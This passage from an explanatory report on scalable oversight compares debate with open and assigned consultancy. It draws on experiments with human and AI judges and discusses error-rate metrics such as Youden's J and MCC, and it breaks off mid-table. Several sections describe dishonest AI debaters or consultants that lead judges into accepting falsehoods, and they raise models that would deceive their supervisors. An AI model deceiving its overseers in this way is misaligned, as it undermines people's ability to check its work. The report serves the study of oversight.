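This difference does not show in overall accuracy. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the two protocols were roughly equal for the strongest judge, and open consultancy was more accurate for the weaker ones. The model was right so often that a small loss in judge accuracy on its correct answers could outweigh a large gain on its wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues still regard the result as favourable to debate, because a judge who approves wrong answers during training will reinforce them. For the payments company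 too, an approved fault may cost far more than an unnecessary second review.

The formula above assumed that *f*, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, was the same under both kinds of consultancy. In these experiments, *f* was lower under open consultancy, probably because a model tends to choose wrong answers on harder questions, where the judge is also weaker, whereas the experimenter assigns wrong answers on easy and hard questions alike. An experimenter therefore cannot use *t* and *f* from assigned consultancy to predict the score under open consultancy.

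Open debate was also at a disadvantage because the second debater had to attack the protagonist's answer even when both copies of the model would have chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose freely, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* recommends allowing them to propose the same answer. The judge would then learn something from an objection, since the second debater could have agreed.

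### When people defer to the model

Recchia and colleagues applied the same demanding baseline to human judges. They first reanalysed the chats from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people with an unreliable assistant had scored higher than either they or the assistant did alone. On the factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

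This pattern suggests that people may have answered the questions they knew and copied the assistant on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses the others, which gives a score of 55%. The assistant is right on 65% of questions, regardless of which ones the person knows. Together they score 40% + (60% × 0.65) = 79%, well above either alone, even though the person has not examined any arguments. This gain disappears once the assistant correctly answers every question the person knows.

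The reanalysis does not prove that people did this, because harder questions would also lead to longer chats and more mistakes. On questions about long stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between chat length and accuracy. Participants had five minutes on those questions and could not have known the answers beforehand, so the gains there need another explanation.

In the first of their own two experiments, people who could chat with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Those who had first read its arguments for both sides scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. Comparing assisted people only with unaided people would not have revealed that the assisted people were less accurate than the model.

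The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people check that particular answer.

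The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%, again just below the model's own 75%. This null result is informative about accuracy on these questions because the 95% interval for the list's effect, estimated from the spread of individual scores, runs from about 3 points worse to 1 point better. That excludes the gain of roughly 8 points that the experiment was designed to detect. A planned secondary analysis of participants' probabilities found that those with the list improved slightly less.

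For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, the researchers also asked experts which of its six suggestions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experts picked 39% on average, so the list was a weak aid, and the result is little evidence of how much a better list could help.

Research also made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that clearly contradicted the answer and took this as support for it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Michael and colleagues' experiment could not have shown such an effect because its judges began each debate with no strong opinion.

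Neither experiment tested debate with replies, and Recchia and colleagues say they can infer little about scalable oversight in general from their results. But they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-authored, studies debate directly.

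Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge* that AI judges were more accurate after proposer–critic debate than after open consultancy in all eight combinations of models and subject. The difference was statistically significant in five. The largest gains, about 11 points, were on logic puzzles with recent models from Google and Anthropic. On code, two of the three pairings gained about 1 point or less, which could easily be chance.

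### Honest and dishonest consultants

The main objection to open consultancy is that it may test the judge only with an honest consultant. Developers had tuned the models in these experiments to be honest and helpful, so deferring to them works well. Scalable oversight is also meant for models that would deceive their supervisor if they could, and a high score with an honest consultant is poor evidence of how the judge would do with those. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, made a similar point in a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*. He accepted that open consultancy seemed the more realistic baseline, but said researchers need to test the adversarial setting. Without it, he wrote, "we're just playing around with scaffolding methods". In the experiments he was discussing, the critic was also free to agree with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates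 were not adversarial and said they wanted to test both adversarial and non-adversarial debates.

One of the researchers who had used the even split in assigned consultancy gave another reason for it in reply to Roger's proposal. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising it, which leaves little room for one protocol to do better than another. Starting from 50% makes any useful information from the protocol easier to detect. The same researcher argued that the proper counterpart of open consultancy is a form of debate in which the model also chooses its answer.

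Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 study of hidden texts, questioned whether the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood when nobody argues back. He said he could argue plausibly that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. In a debate, the judge would have to compare the two. Open consultancy depends on true answers being easier to argue for convincingly, and if Khan is right, they may have that advantage only when there is an opponent. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better than open consultancy for very capable models, but said that only experiments can show when and on which tasks this begins to matter.

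Roger also accepted that assigned consultancy is useful as a "debugging baseline", because it gives more information to researchers trying to make debate work. Open consultancy suits a developer who wants to know how best to get answers from an expert she does not trust. An experimenter who runs both can interpret a mixed result. If debate beats assigned consultancy but loses to open consultancy, as in Experiment A, the opponent helps the judge resist falsehoods, but this model gives too few false answers for that help to outweigh the drawbacks of having an opponent. If debate beats neither, the opponent is not helping even when half the answers are false, and the experimenter should examine the critic and the judge before checking how often the model is right.

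Neither baseline shows whether a consultant that had learned to win the judge's approval would stay honest. In a comment on the study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger suggested training a consultant to be convincing while adding a very small reward for bad answers. If it still chose the truth, its honesty would have to be due to the judge rather than to the good behaviour the model started with.

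## Measuring how often, and in which direction, the judge errs

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, and the consequences differ. Accuracy counts both errors the same way, so in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues it did not show how readily judges accepted the model's wrong answers under open consultancy.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs for the payments company, and 700 of them are sound. One reviewer accepts every program. Another accepts 490 of the sound programs and 90 of the faulty ones.

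| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound programs accepted | 700 of 700 | 490 of 700 |
| Faulty programs accepted | 300 of 300 | 90 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 30% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Both reviewers give 700 correct verdicts, but the first accepts every faulty program. The second accepts 210 fewer faulty programs but rejects 210 sound ones, so she is the better judge whenever a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.

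In training, the direction of the judge's errors usually matters. Elasky and colleagues argue in *When does debate help a weak judge* that rewarding a faulty program teaches the model to write more programs like it, while failing to reward a sound one mostly wastes a good example.

Some AI judges behave much like the first reviewer. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), language models judged feedback on 366 incorrect high-school programs. They recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would assess about 75% of our 1,000 programs correctly but accept 225 of the 300 faulty ones.

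### Choosing a single number

The two error rates together describe the judge's mistakes, but researchers often want one number to compare protocols. Several such measures are in use, all calculated from the same four counts: right answers accepted (*a*), wrong answers accepted (*b*), right answers rejected (*c*) and wrong answers rejected (*d*).

- Youden's J = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*). This is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a different scale, since it equals (J + 1)/2.
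- Macro-F1 is the average of 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), the F1 score for right answers, and 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*), the F1 score for wrong ones. Each F1 score is high only if the judge finds most answers of that kind and seldom applies the label to the other kind.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)). It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses.

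The last column below keeps the second reviewer's error rates but gives her a better model, which writes 950 sound programs out of 1,000.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Second reviewer, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MCC | Undefined, by convention 0 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

The first reviewer's MCC is undefined because she never rejects anything, which puts a zero under the fraction.

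Youden's J stays at 0.40 when the model improves, because it depends only on the two error rates. It is therefore suitable for comparing judges across tasks on which the model's accuracy differs, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for evaluating AI judges partly for this reason. MCC falls because the reviewer's rejections have become much less reliable. Only 35 of the 320 programs she now rejects are faulty. MCC suits an experimenter who wants to know how far to trust the verdicts on a particular set of answers.

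Statisticians disagree about which of these measures to prefer. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and F1 can be far too high when one class is much larger than the other, and favour MCC because it is high only if all four counts are good. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer it to Youden's J. The choice matters less in an oversight experiment if the judge sees the same answers under both protocols, because the share of right answers is then the same and either measure gives a fair comparison.

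Macro-F1, like MCC, gives weight to the rarer class, so a judge who accepts everything scores poorly. But it also depends on how often a judge accepts answers, even when the judge is guessing, so a protocol could raise macro-F1 just by making the judge less inclined to agree. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts a random half scores 0.50, and one who accepts a random 90% scores 0.40. Youden's J is 0 for both.

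An experimenter who knows both error rates can also correct a misleading acceptance rate. The second reviewer accepts 580 of the first 1,000 programs, which makes the model look 58% accurate when it is 70% accurate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring the judge's error rates on a sample with known answers and adjusting for them:

true share of right answers = (share accepted − false positive rate) / J

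This gives (0.58 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.70 for the second reviewer. The first reviewer would accept every program however bad the model was, so J is zero and no correction is possible.

### Why debate lost to consultancy in early 2026

Elasky and Nakasako reported a mostly negative result in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (2026), and used the judge's false positive rate to look for the cause. GPT-5-nano judged debates by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems with automated tests and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

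The debaters chose their own positions. In some debates, two models each proposed a solution, and in others, one model proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The judge could rule that both participants were right or that both were wrong. Each form of debate had a matching consultancy, in which the models explained their solutions without interacting. In another baseline, the judge saw only the proposed solutions, not the speeches.

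The 16 comparisons between debate and consultancy covered two sets of tasks, two pairs of models, one or two proposers, and speeches that were or weren't selected from four drafts. The judge was less accurate with debate in 11 comparisons, equally accurate in four, and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, the judge was at least as accurate without any speeches. The judge had gained from seeing a stronger model's solutions, and the arguments had added nothing further.

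On programming problems with two proposers from the GPT-5 family, the judge's false positive rate (the share of wrong solutions it accepted) was 30% when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. The difference was concentrated in rounds where both proposers were wrong, in which the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge that sees two confident models answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

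Overall accuracy gives little weight to this failure, because both proposers were right in 82% of these rounds, so both were wrong in at most 18%. But a supervisor most needs the judge to object when both proposers are wrong.

Elasky and Nakasako also compared the verdict on each question with and without speeches. Consultancy changed only 4.6% of verdicts. Debate with two proposers changed 21%, and 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. At most 24% improved it, so the speeches lowered accuracy by at least 21% × (0.76 − 0.24), or about 11 percentage points. A judge who ignored the debate could not have produced this pattern.

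Debate won only one comparison, in single-proposer debates about ARC-AGI puzzles. The models selected the best of four drafts for each speech, which raised accuracy under debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Debate's false positive rate fell by 14.7 points and consultancy's barely changed, so better speeches mainly helped the judge reject wrong solutions.

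The 90% figure is now in doubt. In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues traced the inflated rate to errors in the programming benchmark, whose tests failed some programs that met the written specification. A judge who accepts such a program is correct but is scored as making a false positive error. If the debaters had shown the judge that the program was sound, debate would wrongly appear to have made the judge less accurate.

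This can explain at most part of the negative result. When two models proposed solutions, debate was significantly less accurate than consultancy in six of eight comparisons. Only four of the eight comparisons used the programming problems, so at least two of those six results came from ARC-AGI, where a solution is right only if every cell of the grid matches.

### Gains in three pairings out of five

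For their next experiments, Elasky and colleagues dropped debates between two proposers, because a debater has no reason to engage with the other side if the judge scores each debater only on its own solution. They switched to proposer–critic debate, with open consultancy as the baseline, and used programming contest problems and the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The table shows both kinds of error as shares of all verdicts, and the change in macro-F1 in points out of 100.

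| Debaters and judge | Task | Wrong solution accepted, consultancy → debate | Right solution rejected, consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 27.7% → 18.5% | 2.5% → 0.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 18.3% → 8.3% | 0.8% → 0% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 16.0% → 8.7% | 3.5% → 3.4% | +14.0 |
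| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 13.5% → 13.5% | 4.6% → 3.4% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 13.3% → 14.9% | 10.3% → 7.5% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by making the judge accept fewer wrong solutions. About 39% of the solutions Opus 4.6 proposed were wrong. Its judge accepted roughly 70% of those after consultancy and 47% after debate, which is a large improvement but still a poor result for a supervisor.

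The two null results are fairly precise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.9 points worse to 3.7 points better for gpt-oss, and from 3.4 points worse to 3.1 points better for the small Qwen judge. These intervals rule out a gain as large as in the other three pairings.

In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge*, Julian Michael objected to macro-F1. He argued that consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so the measure might favour debate even if judges were no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues agreed that this could happen and checked. For the larger Qwen pairing, they calculated the scores judges would get by accepting solutions at random, at the same rates as the real judges. Debate's advantage would have been about 1 point instead of 14. The gains also remained when measured with Youden's J. In the same Qwen pairing, balanced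 accuracy rose by 14.3 points and plain accuracy by only 7.6, because most of the improvement was on wrong solutions, which were about a quarter of the total.

Elasky and colleagues propose that success requires a critic that is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims against the solution. They first considered a different explanation for the split, that models are often better at checking solutions than at producing them. This gap cannot explain why only some pairings succeeded, because the debaters in all five had it. They solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of the solutions correctly.

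In one of their programming problems, for example, the task was to build a tree of *n* points so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached by attaching every other point directly to the root, but the proposer's program rejected *s* only if it was below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs from the problem statement and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked it out again and tried a new case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the minimum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The program would have accepted this impossible case, so the judge rejected the program.

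In a gpt-oss debate, the critic also found a real fault, but the judge did not use it. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The judge wrote a table of checks, and the row for zero referred to a special case that the program did not contain. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Rebuttals changed few verdicts where debate helped, and they brought no measurable benefit in the other two pairings either. However, they changed the direction of the small Qwen judge's errors. With the critic's opening speech alone, the judge wrongly accepted a solution in 11.1% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 11.4%. With the rebuttals, those figures were 14.9% and 7.5%. The total error rate barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.4%, so an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have concluded that the rebuttals had no effect.

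### Did the judges check the critique or copy it?

Elasky and colleagues measured checking by having Claude Opus read the judges' verdicts and answer a fixed set of questions about each. Had the judge worked through the problem itself? Had it relied on what a participant said? Had it made up an explanation for a wrong verdict? They then sorted the reasoning into four types:

- verification, in which the judge does its own work, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample
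- shortcut, in which it repeats a participant's claim as if that were a check
- frame inheritance, in which it tests the solution only against the proposer's own account of the task
- rationalisation, in which it builds an argument for a wrong verdict

Claude Opus reviewed all the verdicts on the puzzles and a sample of those on the programming problems. The sample had about 20 transcripts for each combination of solution (right or wrong) and verdict (accept or reject). No person had tested whether Claude Opus's labels were reliable, so large differences between pairings deserve more trust than any single percentage.

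Claude Opus found verification in 91–100% of correct verdicts after a full debate in the three successful pairings, but in only 53% of the small Qwen judge's and even fewer of gpt-oss's. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge* therefore said that the successful judges tended to do their own checking.

Elasky and colleagues changed their view when they rewrote *When does debate help a weak judge* in June 2026. The new version describes the judge's behaviour as "likely just rubber stamping". As evidence, it compares the judge's recall (here, the share of cases it classified correctly) when the critic was right and when the critic was wrong.

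| Debaters and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 90% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 88% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 78% | 52% |

A judge that always copied the critic would score 100% when the critic was right and 0% when it was wrong, so these judges did not copy blindly. But the larger Qwen judge, which had appeared to verify almost every time, still lost 41 points when the critic was wrong.

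The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The high verification rates cover only correct verdicts, so a judge who followed a mistaken critic into a wrong verdict would not have lowered them. The labels also record whether the judge wrote out a check, not whether the check decided the verdict. A judge may adopt the critic's conclusion and then write working to match it. In the Gemini pairing, critic and judge each accepted a wrong solution in 8.3% of all cases. Copying would produce equal rates, but careful checking of good critiques might too.

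The recall comparison doesn't prove copying either, since critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would also do worse alone. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the same problems with and without the critique would remove most of this confound. A stronger test would be to show the judge the same solution twice, once with a sound critique and once with a flawed one. If the verdict agrees with the critique both times, the judge is copying.

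Three of the eight pairings in the June version were new and covered mathematics. Their results look less favourable to debate when the baseline is a judge who saw only the solution.

| Debaters and judge, mathematics | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

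The figures are macro-F1 scores. In all three pairings, the consultant's speeches lowered the judge's score compared with seeing the solution alone. Debate counts as a success for gpt-oss because it beat consultancy, but it only brought the judge back to its score with the solution alone. The small Qwen judge scored lower with debate than with the solution alone, and only the larger Qwen judge scored higher.

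### How much five pairings can support

The proposed condition fits all five original pairings, but five is a small number. Three pairings can be chosen from five in ten ways, so an irrelevant property that held for three of them would match the successes one time in ten. Elasky and colleagues also considered more than one property, which makes a chance match more likely. The successful pairings were also the most capable, so general ability fits the results equally well. Debaters and judge always came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. Elasky and colleagues describe the condition as a good explanation of their own results, not as an established law.

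Their best evidence comes from changing only the judge. They kept the transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing and replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The condition implies that debate's advantage should shrink, because the critic is no longer clearly stronger than the judge. The advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. Macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while macro-F1 after debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837.

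This supports the first part of the condition, although a judge who already does well alone has less room to improve, however good the critic is. The second part has had no comparable test. An experimenter could train or instruct the same judge to check critiques more carefully, confirm that it does, and see whether a null result becomes a gain.

### When fact-checking made the judge worse

Classifying mistakes by cause can show whether a failure came from the protocol or from other parts of the experimental setup. The experiment in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* illustrates this. It used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, debated each question three times, which gave 318 transcripts. The judge was either the same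 model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

Only the debaters had the descriptions. The judge could query a separate model, called the oracle, to check whether the text supported a particular statement. The oracle returned yes, no or "not addressed". One debater was always right and the other always wrong, so the judge's error rate was the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | Llama 70B judge | Llama 8B judge |
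|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

Both judges unexpectedly made more mistakes when they could ask one question to check facts than when they could ask none. The increase is clear for the larger judge but could easily be chance for the smaller one. On a subset of 39 transcripts, the larger judge made no mistakes when it could ask 20 questions, so the harm seems to come from checking only a little rather than from checking itself.

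The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions to the oracle but wrongly with them. One of the two main causes was that the oracle told the judge that a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater was false. For example, a judge asked whether one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention any dispute, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of no. This type of oracle error accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

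In the other type, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge took this as evidence for the dishonest debater's whole case. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this type.

The two judges therefore need different fixes, even though their accuracy fell by the same amount. Most of the larger judge's new mistakes came from a faulty oracle, so they are weak evidence about debate. The smaller judge's new mistakes came mainly from choosing poor questions and reasoning badly about the replies, and a perfect oracle would not have prevented them. The percentages are rough and cover only the mistakes that appeared when the judge could ask questions, not the 18.6% of debates that the smaller judge got wrong without an oracle.

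### What to record

An experimenter should report the false positive and false negative rates for every condition, including one where the judge sees the answer without arguments. The judge should evaluate the same answers in each condition. Otherwise the rates may differ because the model's mistakes were easier or harder to spot, rather than because of the protocol.

The judge's instructions should stay the same as well, because they can push its errors in one direction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an AI judge that read example verdicts before judging answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of answers in one dataset and 83% in another, which was 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. When the same share of examples were rejections instead, its acceptance rate was within 1.5 points of the human rate.

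Judge instructions can favour one protocol even when they are identical across protocols. Elasky and colleagues told their judges to be sceptical of the proposer's defence. When they removed those instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, consultancy improved and debate hardly changed, so debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Repeating an experiment with a second version of the instructions would show how much of the result depends on the wording.

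Papers should also report both error rates separately for each combination of right and wrong participants. With two proposers, the combinations are both right, one right and neither right. With a proposer and a critic, they depend on whether the proposer's solution was right and whether the critic assessed it correctly. In the Opus pairing, the critic approved a wrong solution in about 20% of all debates. Neither participant told the judge that anything was wrong in those debates, so a better critic would probably help more than a better judge there.

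Finally, the experimenter needs to count the verdicts that the transcript changed, counting those it corrected separately from those it made wrong. Carro and colleagues do this for judges who start with a belief about the answer. Suppose the second reviewer from the start of this example first judges the 1,000 programs alone and then reads a debate about each.

| | Wrong verdict becomes right | Right verdict becomes wrong | Net change |
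|---|---|---|---|
| 700 sound programs | 120 | 20 | +100 |
| 300 faulty programs | 10 | 110 | −100 |

The debates changed 260 of her verdicts but left her accuracy at 70%, so accuracy alone would show a null result. They made her more willing to approve programs. She now accepts 190 of the faulty ones instead of 90, which raises her false positive rate from 30% to 63%. They also made her much worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones, as shown by the fall in Youden's J from 0.40 to 0.21.

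AI judges can also change their verdicts by chance when they see the same material twice. Running the judge again without the transcript shows how often this happens. If the rate were 4%, the 4.6% of verdicts that changed under consultancy in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment would be almost entirely noise, but the 21% that changed under debate would still indicate a real effect.

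## Human judges, model judges and their prior beliefs

Many recent debate experiments use AI models as judges because they are cheap and fast, even when the intended supervisor is a person. Kenton and colleagues, for example, described the model judges in their 2024 experiments as stand-ins for human judges. A failure with a model judge is evidence about human judges only if its cause would affect them too.

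Suppose the payments company's debaters never quote the faulty line. Neither a human reviewer nor a model judge can find it in the transcript, so a failure by one predicts a failure by the other. But a model may also fail because it had little training in judging debates, and that kind of failure is no evidence about how the reviewer would do.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that if a debater opens with a falsehood the judge believes, no reply may be able to change the judge's mind. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held in 29% of the mistaken verdicts.

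### Asking for the judge's answer twice

An experimenter can measure the effect of prior beliefs by asking for the judge's answer before and after the debate. A wrong answer that becomes right is a correction, and a right answer that becomes wrong is a corruption. Let *A* be the share of judges who start out right, *C* the share of wrong answers that become right, and *K* the share of right answers that become wrong. Then:

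change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *C* − *A* × *K*

The same debates can therefore make one group of judges more accurate and another less accurate. Suppose the debates change 30% of wrong answers to right ones and 10% of right answers to wrong ones. Judges who start at 50% accuracy gain 10 percentage points, while judges who start at 85% lose 4.

Asking twice can itself affect the result. Some people will change their answer because they see the question again, and others will keep their first answer because they have committed to it. Random guessing can also produce a change. If people guess at random both times, *C* and *K* are both 50%, and the expected change is 50% − *A*. A group that starts at 41% through bad luck would then be expected to gain 9 points even if nobody read the debate. A control group that answers twice with no debate in between would show how large these effects are.

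### People who judged unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used this design in a study published in October 2026, an extended version of a paper accepted at NeurIPS. They wrote 100 pairs of claims on ten developments that most people know little about, such as black-hole imaging and nuclear fusion. In one pair, the true claim was that a fusion experiment, the Joint European Torus, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false claim was that it had failed to generate any plasma.

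Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Each of the 507 human participants judged a single debate or consultancy. About half began with a true general belief about the topic (for instance, that controlled fusion exists) and half with a false one, so both corrections and corruptions were possible.

| What participants did | Right before | Right after |
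|---|---|---|
| Read a debate, then judged the same claims again | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged related claims | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the change in the first row is statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, after a correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy but consultancy does not.

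The first group's gain of 16 points is hard to interpret because the group started below 50%. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If everyone had guessed at random the second time, the expected gain would have been 8.7 points. The final score is also not clearly better than guessing, since 92 people guessing at random would score at least that far from 50% about one time in six.

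The comparison with consultancy has a related problem, because a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two changes differ. The debate group's accuracy changed by 18.8 points more than the consultancy group's, but it finished only 8.9 points ahead because it had started about 10 points behind. The change is the fairer measure if the debate group happened to include less knowledgeable people, but final accuracy is fairer if its members had just made unlucky guesses. The second explanation seems more likely, because Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people would know. The percentages are consistent with 80 people in the consultancy group, so a simple 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy runs from debate being 6 points worse to 24 points better.

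The two discussion groups provide better evidence that people learned from the debates. People in these groups also judged the debated claims twice before any discussion began, and they started close to 50%, so guessing again cannot explain their gains. Across these two groups and the first group, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with an interval of roughly 53% to 64% that excludes chance. Debate led consultancy by 10 points, but that lead is uncertain (the interval runs from 2 points worse to 22 points better) because so few people had a consultant.

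Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related claims. People in the second row read about one claim and then judged another on the same topic. Their accuracy was within 0.8 points of that of people who judged the claim they had read about, but the interval for the difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3. Accuracy on related claims could therefore be up to 13 points lower, enough to eliminate the benefit. Showing that two conditions give similar results requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, and this difference is too uncertain to pass one with any useful margin. Accuracy on related claims was also not significantly above chance.

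### People with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already run a similar experiment on a subject on which people hold stronger beliefs. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These judges evaluated claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued in both debates and consultancies, using reference sources the researchers supplied, and judges could ask questions.

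Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, leaving debate significantly ahead by 10 points (*p* < 0.01). This is stronger evidence for debate over assigned consultancy than the later study provides. However, each protocol had 448 sessions and the study had only 68 people, so many sessions came from the same people. A test that treats those sessions as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

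The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report imply these counts:

| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Corrections | Corruptions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 36 | 20 | +16 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 35 | 52 | −17 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 38 | 23 | +15 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 44 | 33 | +11 |

Rahman and colleagues describe debate as most beneficial for people with mainstream beliefs, but they measure the benefit as debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for this group and 4.7 for sceptics. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups.

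For the mainstream judges, debate produced almost exactly as many corrections as consultancy, so its whole advantage came from causing fewer corruptions. Of the 52 corruptions under consultancy, 46 occurred when a consultant argued for a falsehood the experimenters had assigned and the judge had started out right. A consultant free to choose its answer would probably have caused fewer corruptions, and debate's advantage might have been much smaller.

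Debate also made people's confidence more informative. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. This score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate. Carro and colleagues found that confidence was a stronger signal of accuracy. Among people who had judged the debated claim, accuracy was 61% overall and 75% for verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, which made up 28% of the total. An experimenter could keep the confident verdicts and send the others to a second judge.

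In both studies, people became more accurate after a debate but not after an assigned consultancy. The gain was 7 points in the earlier study and 16 in Carro and colleagues' study, but the 16-point gain comes from the group that started below chance. Across all three of Carro and colleagues' groups, the gain was 10 points, which is much closer to the earlier result.

### Models with assigned beliefs

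Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with less encouraging results. They first tested the judges without assigning them beliefs, then used the system prompt (standing instructions to a model) to give half of them a true general belief about the topic and the other half a false one.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned beliefs, overall | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
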